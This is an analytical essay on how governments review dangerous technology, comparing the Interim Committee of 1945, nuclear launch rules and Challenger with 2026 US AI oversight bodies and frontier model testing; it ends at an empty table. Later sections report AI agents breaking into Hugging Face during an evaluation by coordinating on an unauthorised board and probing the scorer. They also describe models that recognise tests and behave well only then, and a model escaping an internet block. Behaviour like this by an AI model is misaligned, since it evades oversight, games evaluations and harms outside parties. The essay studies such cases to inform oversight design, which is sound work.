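The committee and the panel met on 31 May with General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. According to Lieutenant Gordon Arneson's minutes, they spent much of the day on future weapons and on what to tell the Soviet Union. Marshall asked about inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test, and Byrnes objected. They also discussed targets. Stimson concluded, with general agreement, that the United States could not warn Japan and should not concentrate on a civilian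 area, but should impress as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. The minutes don't record anyone pointing out that such a place is largely a civilian area.

Participants later recalled that over lunch they discussed a harmless demonstration of the bomb. Lawrence thought the discussion took about ten minutes. People objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site, and that even a successful demonstration might not persuade Japan to surrender.

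On 1 June the committee adopted Byrnes's proposal to use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The committee left the final choice of target to the military. Marshall had been more cautious three days earlier. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, recorded him suggesting that the first strike be on a purely military target, such as a large naval base, and that people then be warned to leave the industrial areas that might be hit next. The minutes of 31 May do not show Marshall pressing the point.

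### What the Interim Committee decided

The committee had legal authority only to advise, and much of the decision had already been made in practice. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". A special air unit had been training since that winter, and the project had cost nearly $2 billion. By 28 May a separate Target Committee of officers and scientists had narrowed its list to Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. Stimson later removed Kyoto over Groves's objections.

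The committee could still influence whether Japan got a warning and what sort of target American planners preferred, and it endorsed the harshest option under discussion on both questions. It also advised on publicity and on what to tell the Soviet Union, and helped to prepare legislation, which was closer to its original job.

The order sent to the air force on 25 July permitted the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs "as soon as made ready", so the second bomb, on Nagasaki, required no new decision. Truman stopped further atomic attacks on 10 August, after that bombing. A reviewing body that approves a first deployment should therefore say whether its approval covers the next one.

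### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

In Chicago, seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck completed a report on 11 June. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Arthur Compton left it for Stimson with a covering note in which he complained that the scientists had ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save.

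Harrison referred the question to the scientific panel. On 16 June its four members acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also claimed no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised, so their firmness about its use is a little surprising. The committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June, ten days after Franck's group had finished its report. Historians have found no good evidence that Stimson read that report.

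Bard was the only member to change his mind. On 27 June he wrote that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. He left the government within days and had no further say.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project and had belonged to Franck's group, tried to reach Truman with a petition dated 17 July that had 70 signatures. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. Arthur Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, who forwarded it to Groves around the day the attack order went out. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Arneson later recorded that officials saw no useful purpose in sending it to the White House because they considered the matter settled.

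Not every scientist in Chicago agreed with the petitioners. In a poll of 150 of them on 12 July, 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% preferred whatever military use would be most effective. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 13% wanted to avoid military use. A "military demonstration" could mean a strike on an empty harbour or an attack like the one on Hiroshima, so both sides could claim the largest group.

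Officials had set up the committee in a way that worked against the dissenters from the beginning. The dissenters' only regular channel to it was the panel, whose four members had spent years making the weapon work. On 31 May the committee allowed the panel to tell other scientists that it existed, and described its subjects as control, organisation, legislation and publicity. It left out the use of the bomb, although it discussed this the same day. Groves complained at the meeting about scientists of "doubtful discretion", and the group agreed to postpone dismissing them until after the bomb's use, or at least its test.

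Stimson defended the process in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947 as a careful search for the least bad way to end the war. Later historians have been less sure how much officials searched. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argue that officials inherited the assumption that they would use the bomb and mainly discussed how. Gar Alperovitz gives Byrnes more responsibility and thinks that a wish to impress the Soviet Union weighed heavily. Richard Frank replies that intercepted messages showed Japan's leaders were far from accepting surrender, so a recommendation to wait would have won little support, whoever sat on the committee. Groves later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference".

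Alex Wellerstein suggests that Truman may not have understood what he was approving. In his diary for 25 July, Truman wrote that the target would be soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". If he believed this, the only person who could have said no did not know that the bomb would kill women and children, because the target had been described as a war plant.

### The Super Intelligence Force

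The Super Intelligence Force takes its name from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that made "super intelligence" the administration's term for AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the civil service's personnel office. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

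All four have law degrees. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his tenure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. That experience is useful for making companies disclose bad news. The Interim Committee had faults, but three of its members could follow a technical argument unaided.

The White House gave few details at first, but reporters obtained the charter. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, citing Politico, lists the NSA and the health department among the members. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Sacks are outside advisers. Wiles may extend the Force's 120 days or move its functions to another agency. She could therefore turn the temporary task force into a lasting institution without a vote in Congress, or let it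 lapse.

The charter concerns advice and coordination. Members are to report on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says they will also recommend improvements to the federal response "under existing authorities". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that they will consider a legal duty on companies to report breaches and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A general duty to report would probably need a new statute. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would leave the main job of managing risk to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

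Trump created the Force to keep America in the lead, so promoting AI is part of its purpose. Clayton argues that coming second would itself be dangerous because adversaries would have the better systems. He may be right, but a chair who believes this will find it hard to recommend pausing any model that a rival could soon match.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned the president's science council to report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Sacks, who co-chairs that council, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, so he is an awkward choice to oversee the evidence.

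Stan reports that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and made an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications their first case. Michael is building a system for companies to report such incidents early. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. On 3 December, members met the companies that had signed the September accord and repeated the government's view that recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. Outsiders would need to see the analysis behind that view to judge how far to trust it.

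Companies may also wonder who will read their incident reports. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department has created a task force that coordinates civil and criminal AI cases and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. This arrangement helps if a company conceals a serious breach, but it could also lead an honest engineer's lawyer to advise her to write less in her reports.

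### The Commerce Department's testing office

Most of the testers work elsewhere. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is still part of the Commerce Department. Its annual budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

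CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall succeeded Burns in April and resigned in July. Bennet (2026) notes in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an official described his post as an interim arrangement from the start. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then. The centre still had no permanent head in November, and an acting director who also has a larger institute to manage is poorly placed to argue with a cabinet secretary.

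The centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June, after the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to halt them while they put Executive Order 14409 into practice, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its staff continued testing. A temporary halt might have been sensible, because details of what a model can hack may help attackers. But by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre had still not resumed them.

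Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If the officials are right, the change could bring the centre money and attention, since the White House makes the important decisions. It could also let political staff soften a finding before anyone else sees it. Because the reporting is informal, Congress would struggle to find out who had changed what.

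The centre had little influence even before this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's staff apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took it offline in June, and that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. Presidential advisers and business leaders seem to have settled the matter among themselves. No law requires the companies or other federal agencies to act on the centre's findings.

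Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit an outside firm's access or replace the firm, while CAISSI's testers can compare rival companies' models and don't rely on any of those companies to renew a contract. Government testing loses most of this advantage if officials can withhold the results.

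### The NSA as judge of civilian models

The NSA's position is stronger. Its director already sets the threshold for covered models, and heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reads the June order as also giving the agency the job of classifying each new model. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models. He did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests.

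There is a good case for the NSA. Its staff already have clearances, and their work includes breaking into computer systems. A civilian tester might find that Larch can penetrate a water company's software, but an NSA analyst might also know that a foreign service has spent two years trying to do so and that Larch would let it succeed. The agency can run such tests on secure networks and has employees who can tell a new method of attack from an old one. CAISSI could not build that capacity on $10 million a year.

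But its expertise covers only part of the problem. A team of hackers may be poor at judging whether a model helps with pathogens or misleads the people supervising it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, also warns that treating model safety as a matter of national security makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In the 1970s the NSA helped with the American government's first public encryption standard, and critics suspected sabotage. Two decades later, cryptographers learned that part of the design had protected it against an attack that was still secret in the 1970s. But the agency had also favoured a short key, which eventually made the standard easy to break. For years outsiders could not tell the helpful advice from the harmful. The administration is also keeping its AI tests private. Cairncross's office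 refused to release key documents about the testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The most serious conflict is that the NSA, which collects intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, may want to exploit the flaws Larch discovers rather than have them repaired. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until hackers obtained the tool it used to exploit the flaw. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted British hospitals.

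A model creates the same temptation on a larger scale. An NSA director with a month's access to Larch could learn how to use it before the banks and hospitals get it, and might reasonably want longer. The June memorandum on national-security AI also directs defence and intelligence bodies to adopt the technology faster, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has fifteen addressees, but they do not include the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses the civilian testers. A rule separating the people who judge a model from those who plan to use it would reduce the conflict, though both groups would still answer to the same director.

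### The Pentagon's steering committee

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the defence secretary to establish a separate committee, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026 to prepare for the armed forces' own use of AI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly lead it. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and senior civilian officials, so Emil Michael has reason to be on both this committee and Clayton's Force.

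Its task is to write policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's. The members must look ahead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and consider how commanders would keep control of it. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the Force's deadline.

Congress can expect the committee's report whatever the White House thinks of it, because a statute created the committee. Its members also command the people who would bear the consequences of a bad system. But the members are all prospective users, and the act gives them no authority over Larch's civilian launch. It also doesn't ask them to approve individual systems for the military, because other officials make those decisions.

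### The British alternative

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian science department and cannot block a launch either. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press gives a larger funding gap. The institute is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The British testers therefore have access to intelligence expertise even though no intelligence agency runs the tests.

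Developers seem to take the British institute's results seriously. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI, its American counterpart. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI was under orders not to publish its assessments and may have reported flaws privately. Still, Leung has access to the prime minister and can use it if a developer ignores the institute. British ministers could remove that access as easily as they granted it, since the institute's influence has no more basis in statute than CAISI's.

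## Setting the threshold and testing the system

No reviewing body has enough testers to examine every new AI model, and most models don't need examining. Before anyone tests Larch, somebody has to write a rule that selects it for testing and exempts harmless models. Governments have based such rules on the amount of computing used to train a model, its measured capabilities and its intended use.

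### Compute, capability and intended use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law on frontier models sets one at 10^26. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the European threshold in 29 days. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so a regulator can learn about planned models before they are trained.

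But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Training figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek imply that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the European threshold. Yet V3 rivalled leading American models of the time on many tests. Users can also get more out of a model after training by letting it work for longer, which a rule about training compute does not take into account. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 kept improving as testers let it process more text. They stopped at 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt and expected further gains beyond that.

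Executive Order 14409 relies on measured capability, which is closer to what a government fears. But someone has to test each model to learn whether it needs further testing, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer that hopes to stay below the threshold has little reason to give its model the best tools and the most time, so a government should run the decisive test itself.

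Capability thresholds also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 the British institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Officials relying on the November estimate would have expected a model at half the threshold to have a successor above it in eight months, but it might have taken less than five.

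In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake if the NSA's director both sets the American threshold and applies it. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. But their main sponsor is the Department of War, which the NSA is part of, so they would be more independent of Anthropic than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

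A rule based on intended use suits a product with one purpose. The European Union, for example, regulates AI that screens job applicants more strictly than AI that recommends films. Such a rule works badly for a general-purpose model. Larch was being used to write code at the start of the year and to sort drone footage by September, and its developer might not have listed either hacking or warfare among its uses. The rule works better for armed forces because they usually know what mission they want a system for.

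A sensible rule would probably combine compute, capability tests and intended use. Compute would give officials early notice of a system, test results would determine how closely they examine it, and the intended use could help determine who must sign the approval. American officials already do something similar when they launch nuclear material into space.

### The three tiers for nuclear launches

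Some spacecraft carry plutonium and turn its heat into electricity, and a few carry a reactor. If the rocket explodes, people nearby could breathe in radioactive dust. National Security Presidential Memorandum 20, the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), sorts these launches into three tiers.

| Tier | What puts a launch in the tier | Who authorises a government launch |
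|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times its A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More material than that; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes someone to 5–25 rem; or a reactor fuelled with low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after considering a further safety review |
| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes someone to more than 25 rem; or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The President or, for most civilian launches, the President's science office |

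The International Atomic Energy Agency's transport rules set an A2 value for each radioactive substance, which is lower for more dangerous substances. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an American radiation worker may normally receive up to 5 rem a year. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235, which makes it much less useful for a bomb.

In Tier III, the head of a defence or intelligence agency requests the President's approval through the national security adviser. Other agencies apply to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, who may approve the launch or pass the decision to the President. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers.

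The memorandum also contains safety guidelines, separate from the tiers, that limit the chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to radiation. That chance should not exceed 1 in 100 for a dose between 25 millirem (thousandths of a rem) and 5 rem, 1 in 10,000 for 5 to 25 rem, and 1 in 100,000 for more than 25 rem. Officials need only "seek to ensure" these limits "as appropriate", so a launch that exceeds one is not automatically forbidden.

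Suppose that a rocket fails near the ground once in 50 launches, that one such failure in 100 breaks open the generator, and that one such break in 100 gives somebody more than 25 rem. Multiplying these invented figures gives a chance of 1 in 500,000. That is a fifth of the guideline's limit but twice the trigger for Tier III, so the decision goes to the White House even though the launch meets the guideline.

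Every government launch needs a safety analysis report, with a short summary of how likely a serious exposure is and how many people it might affect. For launches in the upper two tiers, a board reviews the report. Its members come from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and four departments, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission joining where appropriate. They look for gaps in the analysis rather than repeating it. The board starts its review soon after the mission has a conceptual design, so that planners can fill the gaps without delaying the launch.

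The weak point is the choice of who authorises the launch. NASA plans to send a reactor called SR-1 Freedom towards Mars in December 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026). Its HALEU fuel is uranium enriched to less than 20%, so the mission would belong in Tier II unless the accident analysis moved it higher. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who announced the mission, could authorise it himself. He would have to consider the board's findings, but he could overrule them. He would also have little direct experience to draw on, because the United States has flown only one space reactor, in 1965, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*.

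The 2019 memorandum still appears to be in force. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) overrides earlier memoranda where they conflict with it, but it revokes only a 2013 transportation policy and does not mention nuclear launches. The Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies* still listed the memorandum in late August, although that list is weak evidence because it also includes an order reported as revoked. In April, a separate White House (2026) memorandum on space reactors told agencies to look for efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval, such as accepting one another's analyses. This may only avoid duplicated work, but the memorandum also puts pressure on reviewers because it calls for a lunar reactor to be ready for launch by 2030.

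### Why AI has no comparable probabilities

Nuclear analysts can estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of each step because they have some evidence about each one. Rockets have failed often enough to give a failure rate. Engineers can test whether a generator's casing breaks when it hits concrete, and meteorologists know how the wind carries dust. Accidents provide evidence too. In 1964 an American satellite failed to reach orbit, and its generator burned up and scattered plutonium through the upper atmosphere. Designers then built generators to survive re-entry. The final estimates may still be wrong by a large factor, but outsiders can find the step they disagree with and argue about it.

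For Larch, the equivalent steps might be the chances that somebody tries to attack a hospital, that Larch gives useful help, that its safeguards fail and that the hospital's defences fail too. Testers can roughly estimate how much Larch helps. Nobody has a good figure for how many people will try, partly because releasing Larch might encourage them. The steps also depend on one another, because an attacker, unlike the wind, picks the hospital with the worst defences and shares any trick that gets past the safeguards.

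AI harms also have no common unit like the rem, which is used for radiation doses. A reviewer would have to compare a stolen database with a week of cancelled operations, and both with a small contribution to making a pathogen. Scale adds to the problem, because a rocket launches once, whereas a popular model might hold ten million conversations a day. If it did something dangerous in one conversation in a million, it would do so ten times a day.

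An AI launch authority can still borrow much from the nuclear rules. It can publish tiers, name an official for each, require a more senior signature for greater danger, and have a board start work at the design stage. But it would have to define the tiers by what a model has done in tests. Writing a probability such as "1 in 1,000,000" into an AI statute today would mostly encourage developers to invent calculations that produce that number.

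### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

To evaluate a model before deployment, testers need access to it and need to know exactly which version they have, because developers may keep training it until shortly before release. A developer can give them the same online connection that customers will use, or let them read the model's intermediate reasoning as well. An agency with classified test questions will probably want to run the model on secure machines. The White House order makes government access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, since a careless tester could leak the model.

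The testers then choose whether to leave on the safeguards, such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that monitor conversations. Tests with the safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while tests with them off measure what someone might get by stealing the weights or getting round the filters. A reviewer needs both results to see how much depends on the safeguards. In its report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute does not say whether the safeguards were on or how it obtained access, so readers can't tell whether a customer would have had the same success.

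The institute started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. Each exercise tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence, so the institute also built simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

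A model's responses to the same task vary, so the testers ran each model several times. They averaged the results of five runs on the harder exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and ten runs on the company network, with up to 100 million. They directed Mythos Preview to attack the network and gave it access. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

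Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. The testers cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the network.

In the last step, the testers write down what their results support. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in. They could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulations had no active defenders, little of the usual defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. A launch authority deciding about Larch would need to know this, because a large bank has people watching its network at night, while a small water company may not.

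### What ten runs can establish

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the customary 95% confidence level. The table gives the same calculation for other results, treating every run as independent. For results with no failures, it gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result.

| Result | True rates that fit at 95% confidence |
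|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 7% to 65% |
| 6 successes in 10 runs | 26% to 88% |
| No failures in 10 runs | Up to 26% |
| No failures in 100 runs | Up to 3% |
| No failures in 3,000 runs | Up to 0.1% |

For some decisions, the width of the range hardly matters. A single success proves that the attack is possible, and attackers can try again. Even if the true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Three successes were therefore enough to support the institute's conclusion about weakly defended networks.

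Ten runs are much less useful for showing that something does not happen. Suppose Larch never tries to get around its internet block in ten test tasks. If it has probability p of trying on each run, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 26%. Larch could therefore try to get around the block in a quarter of its runs and still have about a 6% chance of a clean record.

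To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, testers need enough runs, n, for (1 − 0.001)^n to fall to 5%. That takes 2,995 runs, or about 3,000, all without a failure. If Larch fails once, the testers need about 4,700 runs in total to make the same claim. Reaching the nuclear memorandum's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 by testing alone would take about three million runs without a failure.

Three thousand simulated attacks are harder to arrange than three thousand short conversations. If each attack took ten hours and the testers could run 50 at once, testing for just one kind of failure would take 25 days, which is most of the maximum window under Executive Order 14409.

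The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is harder to arrange than the computing. Repeating one task 3,000 times mostly shows how the system handles that task. If Larch would misbehave only after finding a real administrator's password, and no test contains one, the testers will see 3,000 runs without a failure and learn nothing about the problem. They would usually do better to vary the tasks and look for conditions that cause failures. Because they would then be seeking out failures deliberately, they could no longer calculate a simple failure rate from the results.

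### Tests that a model recognises

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and clean the exhaust properly only then. A language model might learn to do something similar in training, without any engineer intending it, because developers reward good behaviour in situations that often look artificial.

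In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but a reviewer can't assume that it will. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of its internal use. The records are the best evidence of the three, but the developer owns them.

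Very strong safety results should count for a little less as models improve, because a more capable model may be better at guessing that it is being tested. Evidence of a dangerous capability doesn't need the same discount. If Mythos Preview takes over a network in a test, it has shown that it can do so, whatever it may have guessed about its situation.

### Updates after the review

In May, about a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the British institute published results for a newer version of the model, which Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version took over the company network in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten.

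The rise from three successes in ten runs to six could easily be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The successes on "Cooling Tower" are harder to attribute to luck. An official who had approved the April version because it could not finish that simulation would have had to reconsider within weeks.

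Under the nuclear memorandum, analysts may define a "safety basis envelope", a set of conditions under which they have shown a nuclear system to be safe. A later mission can reuse the analysis if it stays inside the envelope, and otherwise needs further analysis of whatever has changed. An AI reviewer could likewise approve Larch for stated users, tools and test scores, and look again only when an update went beyond them. Somebody would have to rerun the tests on every update to find out, but much of that work can be automated. This seems better than asking a developer whether its update is "substantial", because the developer may not know.

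### The Hugging Face attack

AI systems sometimes cause harm during testing, before there is a release to approve. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

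METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

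The test affected Hugging Face as a deployment would have. Its results would also have been unreliable evidence for any later review, because the agents were investigating the scorer instead of doing the tasks. OpenAI would have needed somebody to check beforehand which networks the agents could reach, who was watching them and who could stop them at any hour. Government testers need the same precautions, especially when they turn off a model's safeguards. A reviewing body that demands more dangerous tests without asking how developers will contain them could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

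### Safety cases

A launch authority needs some way to turn test results, safeguards and doubts into one decision. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to show the regulator how they will control the major hazards. Under a checklist, an operator could satisfy every item and still miss a danger specific to its platform. NASA's handbook on nuclear flight safety also includes a "safety assurance case", so officials want an argument even when they have probability figures.

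Ardley's safety case for giving Larch to the 34 remaining partners might start with the claim that doing so won't appreciably raise the risk of a serious cyberattack. The easiest way to support this would be to show that Larch can't carry out such an attack. Federal testers have already found that it is good at finding flaws in hospital software, so Ardley has to argue from its safeguards. It might claim that:

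1. only trained staff at the partners can use Larch;
2. Larch cannot reach the internet from inside a partner's network;
3. Ardley will notice misuse within an hour and can cut off access immediately.

Each claim needs evidence, such as access logs for the claim about staff and practice drills for the claim about the hour. The memo from the two engineers who saw Larch get around an internet block in March contradicts the second claim. An ordinary report might mention their observation on page 60 as a minor anomaly, but the whole safety case depends on that claim, so Ardley must explain the observation, add another barrier or weaken its conclusion.

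A safety case depends on honest authors. A developer writes one because it wants to launch, and people who set out to prove that something is safe tend to find that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which left about 40% of the hazards "open". Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

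An AI safety case is harder to write than one for an aircraft. The Nimrod's hazards included fuel pipes close to hot air ducts, which an inspector could have seen. Nobody can list all the ways a model might misbehave, so its developer cannot show that the list of hazards is complete. Confidence in a safety case also falls as it depends on more claims. If Ardley's case depends on four independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. For an AI model, such figures would be guesses, though a carefully laid out safety case can make them look like measurements.

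A regulator can reduce these problems by asking the developer to argue in writing that the launch is safe, and asking someone with the same access and no stake in the launch to argue in writing that it isn't. The launch authority reads both documents. Ardley's two engineers would be good people to help with the opposing case, provided that their manager cannot edit it before the authority reads it.

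## Getting engineers' objections to the people who decide

When Ardley's chief executive released Larch to the public, he may never have read the two engineers' memo about the internet block. He could have read in a summary that staff had noted a network issue and were monitoring it, which would have been accurate but useless to him.

NASA lost a warning in much this way in January 1986. Investigators later questioned nearly everyone involved, so we can trace the warning from person to person and see where it stopped.

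### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments against the burning gas inside. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew.

NASA had a careful procedure for approving launches. Contractors certified their parts in writing, managers at NASA's centres endorsed the certificates, and the head of space flight chaired a final review. The final review for the shuttle Challenger took place on 15 January. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by the former secretary of state William Rogers, found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper from these reviews.

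On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) in Florida at launch time the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past some of them and left black soot. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

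At 8:45 that evening the engineers presented their charts to NASA's managers by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, though witnesses remembered his words differently.

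Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch and photographs to argue their case until they realised they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. When Thiokol came back on the line, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. NASA's managers had not heard the private argument, so they took the silence for agreement.

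| Who | Part in the launch | What they knew of the objection |
|---|---|---|
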